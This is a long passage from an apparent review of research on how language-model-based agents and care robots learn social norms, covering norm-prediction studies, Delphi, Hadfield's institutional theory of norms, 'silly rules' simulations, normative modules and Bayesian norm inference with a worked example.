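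A robot also needs more than a predicted average. An average of 5 for playing the radio in the common room could mean that nobody minds much either way, or that half the residents love it and the other half can't stand it. The robot should behave differently in these two cases, but a prediction of 5 would be equally accurate in both.

Newer models also didn't do better in every respect. GPT-5 had the highest *R*² of the four, at 0.91, so it was the best at judging which scenarios are more appropriate than others, but its ratings were further from the human averages than GPT-4.5's. A robot choosing between the sofa and the armchair mainly needs the right ranking, but it also needs accurate ratings to decide whether either choice is acceptable at all.

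The test covered only American norms, and in the comparison across 90 societies, models underestimated how much everyday norms vary. For American norms, though, the result counts against building another general norm bank just to teach a language model what people think of everyday behavior such as singing on a bus.

### Errors that models share

A few scenarios produced large errors. The table shows the average human rating and each model's estimate for some of the scenarios where GPT-4.5 did worst.

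| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |

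Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church were thinking of hymns, prayers and scripture, while three of the models, which rated it too low, responded as if it meant reading a novel. GPT-5 rated it too high. Mumbling in a cinema may be the politest way to speak to the person in the next seat, although the word usually suggests a fault. Films and novels include many scenes of couples kissing in cinemas, but may rarely show how this affects the people sitting behind them. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, because they could not look inside the models.

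A defender of pretraining could reply that some of these problems lie in the wording rather than in the models' knowledge of norms. A robot in an actual church would see whether the person was holding a hymn book. That reply works less well for the job interview, where the phrase is hardly ambiguous and all four models still rated drinking water as more acceptable than people did.

The models also tended to err in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance errors in the human averages would produce some correlation, since an average that happened to be too low would make every model's estimate look too high, but these errors are too small to account for more than about 0.1. The rest presumably reflects what the models have in common, such as similar training text.

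Shared errors are harder to catch. A care home that asked a second model to check the first would often get the same wrong answer twice, and every home using these models would tend to have the same problem. Averaging several models would help less than averaging the participants' ratings, which gives a sensible standard because the participants' mistakes were more varied.

### What general models replaced

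Before researchers could ask a general model about a norm, they trained models for the purpose. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which was to fine-tune a pretrained language model on descriptions of situations paired with moral judgements. Delphi, which was trained this way on norm banks, took a single sentence and returned a judgement such as "rude", "ok", "wrong" or "expected".

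In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on a collection of human judgements. Its developers reported that it was far more accurate than GPT-3 without such training, and took this as a sign that size alone would not give a language model human values. At that time, the judgements clearly added something that pretraining had not supplied.

Delphi judged each sentence in isolation, so it would probably have approved of helping a visitor into an armchair regardless of whose armchair it was. A later system, ClarifyDelphi, could generate questions to get the missing context. A current chatbot can do this without being specially built for it, and the manager can also give it the context in advance.

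The models that Strimling and colleagues tested had no special training for the task, yet they gave graded answers that depended on both the behaviour and the place. This suggests that general models can do much of what researchers built Delphi to do. The evidence is indirect, because they did not test Delphi itself and predicting an average rating is a different task from choosing a verdict.

Collected judgements also still matter, because developers of general models pay people to rate outputs and then train the models on those ratings. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to a jury, since they can be told to apply the developer's rubric rather than their personal preferences. Some developers also train models on written principles. Later training may therefore give today's models part of what Delphi got from a norm bank, in which case pretraining doesn't deserve all the credit.

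General models have also begun to replace the formal languages in which researchers used to write norms for software agents. According to He and colleagues, these languages include conditional rules and temporal logic, and none ever became the standard. Each had its own way of detecting violations. A language model could instead read both the norm and the events in ordinary English.

He and colleagues tested this in a pilot study. They invented a family with two young children and wrote ten household norms, such as that nobody should enter an occupied bathroom and that the person nearest the phone must answer it. A program then generated 80 stories of between 6 and 30 events, in which people walked from room to room and moved objects while the phone rang or the cat meowed. Three people read each story and decided which norms the characters had broken, and the researchers took the majority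 view as correct. GPT-4's answers matched that view 86% of the time. Those of two smaller models with public weights, Mixtral and Llama 2, matched it 81% and 58% of the time.

GPT-4's 86% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. It missed 51% of the violations that people had found, and raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases where people had found none. Together with the overall score, these error rates imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%. Mixtral scored only slightly higher than that.

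The study's design may account for some of the misses. When a model answered that a case was impossible to decide, the researchers counted it as "no violation". They also gave the models no floor plan of the house, which may have made some rules harder to apply. But GPT-4 was right only 62.5% of the time about a rule that fruit and vegetables other than bananas belong in the refrigerator. He and colleagues suspect that the rule conflicted with what the models already knew about storing food. If so, an implicit norm overrode an explicit one, as in the cases Leibo and colleagues describe.

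GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. The study also tested only whether models could apply norms, not whether they could supply or discover them, because He et al. put all ten norms in the prompt. The pilot does show that a general model could attempt the task from a plain description, without examples or formal notation. That saves designers of monitoring systems a lot of preparatory work, even if the first results were poor.

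### The argument from scale

The replacement of Delphi and of formal notations fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general search and learning methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better.

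Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, are a closer precedent for norm banks. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain that such a system combined a store of facts and "if–then" rules, which developers gathered from human experts, with a program that reasoned from them. One of these systems, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections at least as well as specialists. But expert systems failed on questions their rules didn't cover, and adding rules by hand was slow enough to limit what the approach could do, a problem researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

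Norm banks have the same bottleneck. Ziems and colleagues had to pay, test and coach their workers, and GPT-3 then matched the workers' accuracy. The Bayesian learner has it in another form, because someone must supply the list of candidate norms. If Sutton is right, a researcher who spends three years improving either method may find that a larger general model has overtaken it.

This argument applies only to norms that a model could learn from more text. A model trained on ten times as much text would probably know more about bus etiquette in small towns, but it still wouldn't know about the armchair, because nobody has written about it. Norms that people do write about can also change after the text is collected. Leibo and colleagues observe that a model trained only on text from 1950 would have learned very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025.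 More text from 1950 would teach the first model more about the norms of that year, but not how they later changed.

Sutton's examples also have a clear measure of success, which norm learning often lacks. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. A care robot can't make millions of mistakes with real residents, and the clearest sign that it has made one may be silence. Simulated communities provide a clearer signal by marking each violation, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as one.

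Putting a local norm in a general language model's prompt is easy, but the norm lasts only for the current session, and retraining the model for every new norm would be slow and expensive. With an expert system, the user could state a fact and the system would store it permanently, a procedure Bădică and colleagues call "Tell." A language model has no equivalent. In practice, the robot's software could insert the rule about the armchair into the prompt each morning. The home would then depend on a stored list of rules as well as a pretrained model, which is already a small step away from the view that pretraining is enough.

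Given this history, Bădică and colleagues worry that the rush to build agents on language models will lead people to abandon decades of research on multi-agent systems, including work on how norms emerge, and then solve the same problems again.

*The Bitter Lesson* also supports pretraining less clearly than it first appears to. It argues against building in human knowledge by hand and in favour of general learning methods, whatever they learn from. Sutton ends by saying that he wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, not agents that contain what people have already discovered. That counts against a norm bank, but also against relying on a model whose knowledge of norms comes entirely from what people have already written. A robot that could work out for itself whose chair is whose would be closer to what he wants.

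## The case that norms must be learned from the community

People can already do what that robot would have to do. Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that someone who landed in an unfamiliar community, in any place or century, could work out how to behave by watching how its members treated one another. She wants AI systems to have the same ability. She thinks that training models on people's ratings or on written principles, as developers do now, rests on a mistaken picture of how people come to behave acceptably. The residents and staff of the care home share a judgement about the armchair, which nobody reached by averaging the residents' preferences, and what each of them does depends on how they expect the others to react.

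Her view rests on a model of law that she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast.

### How a group produces a norm

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked how rules could work without police or anyone else who can use force. Their model has two buyers and a seller. Suppose the buyers are two care homes and the seller is a laundry. Each home pays £100 a week in advance, and washing its sheets properly costs the laundry £55. If the laundry does one home's sheets badly, it saves the £55. The home can respond only by staying away the following week. That costs the laundry £45 in profit, or £40.50 if it values next week's money at 90% of today's, so it still comes out ahead. If both homes stay away, it loses £81 and would have done better to wash the sheets properly.

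In general, one boycotter fails to deter the seller and two succeed when

δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ),

where *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of doing the job properly and δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. With these figures, *c* has to lie between about £47 and £64.

The second home therefore has to boycott a laundry that has done it no harm, and it has to know when to do so. The two homes may disagree about what a bad job is. One minds creased sheets and the other minds late delivery, and neither can fully predict the other's standards. They need a public source that labels each job as acceptable or not, which Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, call a classification institution. It might be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village. It doesn't need the power to punish, because the buyers do that.

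The labels won't match either home's standards exactly, so each home has to decide whether they match well enough. Suppose that clean sheets are worth £200 to a home and badly washed ones nothing, and that the laundry has an opportunity to skimp on that home's sheets one week in five. Without the threat of a boycott, the laundry always skimps when it can, so the home gains an average of 0.8 × £200 − £100 = £60 a week. Joining a one-week boycott costs the home that £60. If the labels cover a fraction *r* of the jobs that the home considers bad, deterring those jobs is worth £40*r* a week from then on, which has a present value of £360*r*. The home should join if *r* is more than 1/6. The home that starts the boycott takes a bigger risk, since it stays away for two weeks without knowing whether the other will follow. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will, it needs labels that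 cover about 70% of the jobs it considers bad.

Members of a group may thus have good reason to enforce rules that ignore many of their own complaints. Asking each home what it privately considers a bad job would not reveal the rules the two enforce. Asking what is appropriate, as Strimling and colleagues did, probably comes closer.

Once the homes have begun to cooperate, each also learns from whether the other joins a boycott. If one home keeps using a laundry that has broken the rules, the other infers that the rules no longer suit the first home, expects no future support from it and stops boycotting too. The laundry then goes back to skimping. A norm in this model is an equilibrium, a pattern that lasts because nobody gains by departing from it while the others follow it. The laundry avoids what the institution labels as wrong because it expects punishment, and the homes punish because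 they want the pattern to continue.

The rules have to satisfy only the people whose help the boycott needs. If a third home gave the laundry too little business for its loss to matter, the rules would not have to address that home's complaints. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two members of an elite and a peasant. Similarly, a robot that learned only from sanctions might learn very little about what upsets a resident who can no longer object.

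The model was built for law, where an identifiable body deliberately chooses the rules, but nobody chose the rule about the armchair. Hadfield covers such cases by counting any structured way of reaching a shared judgement as an institution, including a conversation among colleagues about whoever left the milk out. This extends the theory to everyday norms but makes it less precise, because such conversations are rarely as public or consistent as the model requires.

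### What a training set leaves out

If this account is right, a norm is a fact about a particular group at a particular time. Two care homes might post the same notice about visitors, but if nobody in one of them has objected to a breach for years, the notice states a norm only in the other. If the residents who care about it move out, the norm ends, even if the notice stays up. A training set records what people had written by a certain date. It may contain excellent evidence about what groups enforced until then, but it can't contain the fact that a group enforces a norm now.

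An audience member at Hadfield's talk suggested that each person must have a mental model of the local norms, which developers could extract by training on that person's judgements. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model and that it helps them predict, but replied that a machine would still have to keep observing, because other people's reactions sustain a norm and those reactions change. Her example was mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* adds that robots trained on old children's stories could help preserve outdated parenting norms.

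Pretraining data may predict a community's current norms well even if it can't contain them, just as last year's bus timetable may predict that a bus will leave at nine tomorrow. Language models predict American norms well, presumably because most norms about buses and job interviews change slowly. The argument for learning from the community is stronger where norms change quickly or differ between groups that look alike from outside.

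The argument has less force for common sense. In Hadfield's example, a robot knocks over a vase because nobody mentioned vases during its training, whereas a human mover would imagine the employer's reaction and walk round it. As with the sweet wrapper, a language model can probably supply the missing common sense.

### Normative competence

Normative competence is the ability to read a group's current norms. Hadfield and her collaborators divide it into detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting future conduct. Each step can fail separately. When the common room falls silent, the robot has to recognise the silence as a reaction rather than a lull in the conversation. It then has to attribute the silence to offering the armchair rather than to the volume of its voice. Finally, it has to stop offering visitors that chair but continue offering them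 others, because offering no seats would avoid the silence but fail at its job.

Competence is measured against an ideal agent that already knows what each group punishes and how. An agent is competent to within ε if, across the range of communities it might enter, its performance after subtracting the cost of sanctions falls short of the ideal agent's by at most ε. The shortfall can't always be zero, because if the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be scolded, every newcomer has to make at least one mistake.

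A competent agent may still behave badly. A robot that took residents' biscuits only when nobody was looking would incur no sanctions, so this measure would not penalise it. Hadfield and her collaborators therefore also require compliance, which they measure by counting violations whether or not anyone punishes them.

They need this second requirement because their theory assumes rational choice. The buyers and the seller do whatever brings them the greatest expected benefit, so a norm restrains them only through its consequences. In Leibo and colleagues' pattern-completion theory, people do what fits the situation and don't maximise anything. In both theories, sanctions hold norms in place, newcomers can learn from the sanctions, and a norm's content may be arbitrary. Leibo also co-authored one of the main experiments on arbitrary norms.

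The theories predict different behaviour when sanctions stop. If the resident moves out and nobody minds about the armchair, a maximiser will offer it to visitors as soon as it finds out and has a reason to, but a pattern-completer may keep offering them the sofa out of habit. Unlike a pattern-completer, a maximiser also has a reason to break the norm when it is alone. Evidence of habit wouldn't by itself refute Hadfield and her collaborators, since they use rational choice as a method and don't claim that it describes how people decide. The difference matters more to a designer, who has to give a maximiser an incentive to comply but may only have to give a pattern-completer the right context.

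### Why groups have arbitrary norms

A pretrained model is least likely to predict the arbitrary norms of a group absent from its training data. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that such norms are still useful. They call them "silly rules" but stress that the people who follow them don't find them silly.

The main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke even the feathers over a grill, and make far more arrows than they need. Over nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned the craft by inferring its purpose might leave out the smoking. But the treatment of one man shows that these practices are norms. He makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers. The others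 mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

To explain why groups keep silly rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punish violations while the rest never do. When an important rule applies, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so the group is worth belonging to only if more than half its members are punishers. Nothing is at stake under a silly rule, but everyone can still see whether the bystander punishes. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, an agent's welfare depends on only one in ten of the bystanders it sees. Agents estimate the share of punishers from what they have seen, and leave when staying no longer seems worthwhile.

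In one experiment, 60% of the agents were punishers, but the researchers gave all of them very little confidence in that figure. After seeing a single non-punisher, an agent would lower its estimate from 60% to 40%. An agent in the stable groups would have to see eleven in a row before its estimate fell below half. When agents lost little by punishing, about 75% of the low-confidence groups with 90% silly rules lasted for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had first lost most of their members. When only 40% of the agents were punishers, and members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

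Silly rules did harm when members were already confident, because enforcing them was a burden and provided no useful information. If the burden was heavy enough, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed.

These agents are members who have lost confidence in their group, but a newcomer is just as unsure. A new care worker who sees one colleague scold another for using the wrong mug learns, without any resident being harmed, that people here speak up about violations. This inference works in the simulation because the punishers are built to enforce every rule, but staff in a real home might be strict about mugs and careless about medicines. The agents also knew all the rules from the start, so the simulation doesn't show how anyone would learn them.

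Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that learned by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry instead of 4. In some groups this berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour to the others, and any agent that hit the offender with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points, while the offender lost 35. Other groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry.

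Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came too late for agents to connect them with the berry. Groups with two taboos consistently avoided it better than groups with one. Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, which they had to master before anyone had a reason to comply. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into punishing the innocent, but no group with two did. The second taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing a pointless rule reduces reward. The taboos were built into the program, and agents were rewarded for punishing offenders, so the experiment can't explain where taboos come from or why anyone would enforce one without a reward.

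Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot in a new place should be less sure about the dress code than about the ban on theft, because silly rules can vary between groups without a reason, while important ones tend not to. They also conclude that when the robot can't follow every rule, it should break the silly ones first.

The second piece of advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because people can't always explain what a custom is for. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. People who do this generally can't explain it except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A language model's training data may well include an explanation of the ash, but it would not include one for an odd custom that exists in only one care home.

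### Competent agents and readable institutions

In her 2025 talk, Hadfield described several projects meant to produce competent agents. One gives a language model a normative module, which at that stage was little more than a prompt telling the agent to pay attention to whom the group punishes and which authority its members seem to follow. Her group was testing whether a newcomer with the module would identify an arbitrary norm better than one without it. She also wants to collect examples of good and bad reasoning about norms and use them for reinforcement learning. Developers already train models this way on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it will be harder to decide which answers about norms are correct.

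Hadfield and her collaborators also outline an agent that would extend Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian approach to cover sanctions. It would infer both what a group's members forbid and how they react to violations. They want such an agent to learn what sanctions have in common across many communities, seek out reliable sources when it is unsure, and warn its owner when an instruction is likely to cause offence.

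The second half of their programme would make the community's norms easier for machines to learn. People learn what is acceptable from gossip, the news and sometimes a lawyer, but an AI agent may work too fast to use these sources or have no access to them. Some existing systems could be adapted to help. The certificates that prove a website's identity could also show that an agent meets certain standards of conduct, and ratings like those on shopping sites could record how it has behaved.

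Their main proposal is a new body, a "model specification institution", whose members the community would choose by its own procedures instead of leaving the choice to AI developers. It would publish written standards, supply training examples and answer agents' questions. A chain of care homes might convene residents, relatives and staff as such an institution, and a robot could then ask it whether visitors may use a resident's chair. Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that the institution's classifications should be public, clear and stable, since each participant has to predict how the others will apply them, and that it should hear arguments about new cases.

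Hadfield suspects that norms are too hard to learn without institutions of this sort, especially in a group with many arbitrary rules. An agent that can ask for a ruling has less need to interpret people's silence. But few households would set up a panel to settle a minor question, such as who may use a particular armchair. The smaller and more local a norm is, the more a robot will have to rely on its own ability to work it out.

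### Whether a pretrained model could do this in context

A defender of pretraining can accept that an agent must interpret its community's behavior when it acts, but deny that this requires a special mechanism. A language model has learned from many stories how people react when someone breaks a rule, and it could apply this knowledge to the reactions in its current input. Its training data would not have to mention the armchair, as long as it included enough examples of such reactions, like awkward silences.

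Research on people gives this reply some support. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that children's early enforcement of norms depends on general-purpose processes. In its account, familiar behaviour makes children feel good and friendly towards the person doing it, while unfamiliar behaviour has the opposite effect. If people can begin with general-purpose processes, a machine may not need a dedicated module either. Current training may also be less rigid than Hadfield suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a constitution favouring judgement over rules should in principle cope better with changing norms, although a model would still need evidence that they had changed.

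Hadfield herself says it is an open question whether a special module is needed, and says of ordinary language models, "Maybe they can figure it out." *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that researchers have not established how people learn the enforcement customs of a new society either.

The reply succeeds only if a pretrained model can infer, from people's reactions alone, a norm it could not have learned in pretraining. Arbitrary norms are a good test of this, and *Reading the Room* used 48 of them, including a rule that contributions must exceed 400 words. The model must also handle reactions that are faint, late or ambiguous, and apply the norm to new cases. It must retain the norm the next day, but drop it once the group stops enforcing it. It must do all this about as well as the same model with a normative module, since otherwise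 the module would be worth building.

Models on their own have not reliably met even the first of these requirements, either in Li and colleagues' simulated community or in the debates of *Reading the Room*. These failures show that current models lack something, but not that only a dedicated mechanism could supply it. If a later model passed every part of the test on its own, Hadfield could still be right about what norms are, but her case for a separate normative module would fail.

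## The case for combining language models with explicit norms

A model that passed every part of that test would have learned the care home's norms without a separate module. The manager might still want the rule about the armchair in writing, so that a second robot, or next year's model, could start from it. People who favour combining language models with explicit norms accept that pretraining has changed how machines learn norms, because a model can now generate plausible ones with very little effort. But they want those norms stored outside the model, where people can check them and other programs can use them. Their designs differ in how much they leave to the model.

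### Drafting and extracting norms

NormBank relied least on the language model, using GPT-3 only to draft lists of roles and behaviours for people to work from. Ziems and colleagues let workers add their own conditions when the lists fell short, so how often workers found what they wanted on the lists is a rough measure of the quality of GPT-3's drafts. They found the role they wanted 91% of the time, but found a suitable entry for what else a person might be doing only 41% of the time.

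GPT-3 later matched the workers at writing the conditions too, but Ziems and colleagues still recommend a mixture of methods. When they asked it who you wouldn't expect to see drinking milk on an athletic field, it described people in warm weather who weren't the coach and weren't there to hydrate. A smaller model trained on the bank gave a sensible answer, athletes in the middle of a game.

In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 both to propose norms and to check them. They split conversations from English-language television scripts and from Chinese text messages, phone calls and videos into five-line pieces, and prompted GPT-3 to list the norms each piece revealed. They then used GPT-3 to assess whether each proposal was a "correct/acceptable social norm", and whether the conversation followed it, broke it or was unrelated to it. They dropped proposals that scored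 too low on either question and kept the rest, a collection of more than 20,500 norms in plain English, each with GPT-3's explanation of its two answers.

Human judges compared NormSage's norms with the output of other methods for 100 conversations, and could mark more than one as best. They marked NormSage's as best 70% of the time. The figure was 26% for GPT-3 with neither the checks nor guidance on what form a norm should take, and adding only the checks raised it to 51%.

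However, a much smaller model, T0pp, was better than GPT-3 at judging the norms GPT-3 had generated. Fung and colleagues collected 100 of these norms that people had labelled, half correct and half incorrect. GPT-3 classified 81% of them correctly and T0pp 82%, but T0pp's confidence separated the correct norms from the incorrect ones considerably better. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept these norms because it generated them.

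The correctness check could also reject the norms that a care home most needs to record. If the robot overheard that visitors mustn't use the window armchair, GPT-3 might well reject this as a social norm, because it isn't one anywhere else. Some entries in the store aren't norms at all. One is that a heavier lunch is more common in Taiwanese culture, but presumably people there don't disapprove of a light one.

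### Learning whose rules count

A store of norms doesn't settle what to do when two authorities disagree. The manager's notice might let visitors sit anywhere, while a senior nurse tells them the armchair is taken. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, including Hadfield, built an agent that learns which authority a community follows (*Normative Modules*, 2024).

The agent runs on GPT-4 and joins an invented farming community called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other members follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The agent's only instruction is to be a good citizen.

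GPT-4 suggests possible actions. For each one, it predicts whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. The module stores a weight for each chieftain outside the model and adjusts these weights with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which reduces a source's weight whenever its prediction is wrong. If each mistake halves the weight, a chieftain who has misjudged the community three times has an eighth of the weight of one who never has.

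Sarkar and colleagues first tested the agent with the module under a single chieftain whom everybody ignored. In a community of five other members, it almost completely stopped picking the fruit she told it to pick, while a GPT-4 agent without the module kept picking a lot of it despite the criticism. With only one other member to learn from, the agent with the module often obeyed her too. In a second experiment, the community followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every condition, while the agent without it often failed to.

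Each condition had only three repetitions, and the other members never wavered. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the stored weights from the effect of simply making GPT-4 consider whether the community would object. The task is also easier than the care robot's, because the chieftains announce their rules and the critics explain in full sentences what the newcomer did wrong. Nobody in the care home has announced a rule about the armchair, so there may be no authority for such a module to find.

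### Norms that constrain an agent's plans

Researchers in multi-agent systems want to use stored norms to control what an agent does. Savarimuthu and colleagues propose an agent that would use a language model to recognise when someone is telling it off, identify the relevant norm and explain its choices. The agent would apply familiar norms, such as greeting people, quickly from memory, and use the slower language model only for unfamiliar cases.

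Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed plan in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. Each norm is a short structured record of who owes what to whom, and under what condition. For example, one norm requires a testing agent to check a coding agent's work for privacy leaks once a task is finished. The language model translates between these records and ordinary language. If the team leader promises to review some code within 24 hours, the model turns the promise into a formal commitment.

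A separate component, the normative reasoner, compares the records with the agent's goals, then its plans, and finally its actions. For example, it would reject a plan to write secret access keys into the code. If a badly configured program recorded users' internet addresses anyway, the reasoner would detect and remove them. In the care home, a reasoner like this could stop the robot from offering a visitor the armchair. Dam and colleagues have built the core of their agent, but the normative reasoning is still future work, so nobody knows how well it performs.

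Violations of a written norm can still be hard to spot. GPT-4 missed about half the privacy violations in He and colleagues' pilot study. Newer models are probably better at this, but the reasoner can be no more reliable than whatever detects the events it reasons about.

A list of rules also leaves a lot undecided. A rule against offering the armchair doesn't specify how the robot should steer an elderly visitor to the sofa without embarrassing him. In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) therefore propose starting from a written description of the agent's role, including its values, responsibilities and limits. They would keep norms and commitments in a separate store and add the relevant ones to the model's input at each decision. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment.

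### A worked hybrid

These designs don't weigh rival explanations of what people do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner does, but a researcher has to give it the candidate norms. A language model could propose the candidates in words and estimate how likely each observed action would be under each one. Bayes' rule would then use those estimates to update the probability of each norm.

Suppose the resident who owns the armchair has been in bed with a cold all week, so the robot has never seen her in it. The model proposes four possible norms, and the robot gives these and the possibility that there is no norm the same initial probability. The robot then sees a visitor pass the empty armchair and take the sofa, and another resident pass it and take a hard chair. Later, a visitor sits on a stool by the window and nobody objects. The table shows the model's estimates of how likely each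 event would be under each of the five candidates, and the probability of each candidate after all three events.

| Candidate | Visitor passes armchair | Other resident passes armchair | Visitor sits on stool by window | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one resident may use the armchair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Armchairs are for residents only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 21% |
| People may sit where they like | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7% |
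| Nobody sits by the window in the afternoon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Visitors may not sit by the window | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2% |

For the top row, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. The five products add up to 0.639, and 0.405/0.639 is 63%.

Suppose the model never generated the top candidate. The same three events then give a 58% probability to the rule that armchairs are for residents only, so the robot would probably start offering the chair to other residents. More evidence makes the error worse. If four more residents walk past the armchair, the probability of the rule that nobody may sit by the window in the afternoon rises to 94%, and the robot will try to stop the owner from sitting in her own chair when she recovers.

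Bayes' rule can't prevent this, because it only compares the candidates with one another. But a program could notice that every candidate had predicted something badly. Under the residents-only rule, the chance that all five residents would pass the chair is about 1 in 400, and under the rule about afternoons, the chance of seeing the visitor on the stool is only 1 in 20. The program could then ask the model for new candidates. If the model proposed that the chair belongs to one person, and the program scored this against all seven events from the same starting probability as the others, its final probability would be 90%.

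Poor estimates cause a different problem, overconfidence. Suppose the robot sees five residents pass the armchair and multiplies the odds of the one-resident rule over no norm by 3⁵, or 243. If most residents like to be near the television and would pass the chair 75% of the time anyway, the correct factor is only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Starting from even odds, the robot would be 99.6% sure of the norm when it should be 71% sure.

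Estimates close to zero are especially risky. Suppose that, after the three events in the table, a visitor sits in the armchair and nobody objects, because the only other person in the room is asleep. If the model estimates the chance of this at 0.5 without a norm and 0.05 under any of the four norms, the probability of the one-resident rule falls from 63% to 39%. The rule would overtake the no-norm explanation again after one more resident walked past. If the model had estimated 0.001 instead of 0.05, the rule's probability would fall to 2%, and the robot would have to see four more residents walk past before the rule regained its lead.

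### Systems that infer rules in words

Several recent systems work roughly this way, though none of those described here learns social norms. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) maintains ten hypotheses written in ordinary language. A language model applies each hypothesis to labelled examples, and the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict the labels well. It discards weak hypotheses, copies strong ones and has the model revise the copies, a procedure called sequential Monte Carlo.

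In one task, the hidden rule was whether the digits in a sequence added up to an even number. The system classified every test example correctly in all three repetitions. When Zhang and colleagues instead ran an earlier method five times and gave the five resulting rules equal votes, accuracy was only 67.2%. The best of the five was always perfect, so the right rule was among them but was outvoted. The system, which weights its rules instead of counting them equally, took about 16 times as long as one run of the earlier method. The tasks were also small and artificial, with 100 correctly labelled examples each, and a care robot would be unlikely to get even ten.

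Zhang and colleagues use fixed scores instead of asking the model for probabilities. A hypothesis scores 0.95 for each label it predicts correctly and 0.05 for each it gets wrong, so a single odd event can't come close to ruling it out. They also flatten the weights early in training, which would reduce the factor of 243 to about 1.7. But the flattening wears off by the end of training, and it would not help if the evidence were misleading throughout.

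In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) pair each rule in words with a short computer program. Running the program shows whether the rule fits an observation, so again the language model doesn't have to guess. Their main aim was to imitate how people learn. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, their method used only five proposals from the language model, yet it predicted which puzzles people would find hard better than an earlier system that searched through up to 500,000 programs. They also report that language models alone didn't solve these puzzles or match people's answers.

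A drawback of imitating people is that a norm learner can also copy their tendency to stick with early guesses. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that rule even when later examples point to multiples of three. The system does the same. A robot that happened to see several visitors avoid the armchair first might similarly keep a rule about visitors even when later examples point to a different one.

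The system can also pick the experiment or question whose answer should change its probabilities most. In the worked example, asking whether a visitor may use the armchair this afternoon would reveal little, because all four norms forbid it. A "no" would raise the probability of the one-resident rule only from 63% to 68%, whereas a "no" to the same question about another resident would raise it to 91%. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated shopping assistant, which found the customer's preferred product more often than ordinary prompting did. But they couldn't write a program to decide whether an answer fitted a product, so they had to go back to using a language model for that step. A care home's norms would often raise the same problem, since no short program can determine whether someone's silence is meant as a rebuke.

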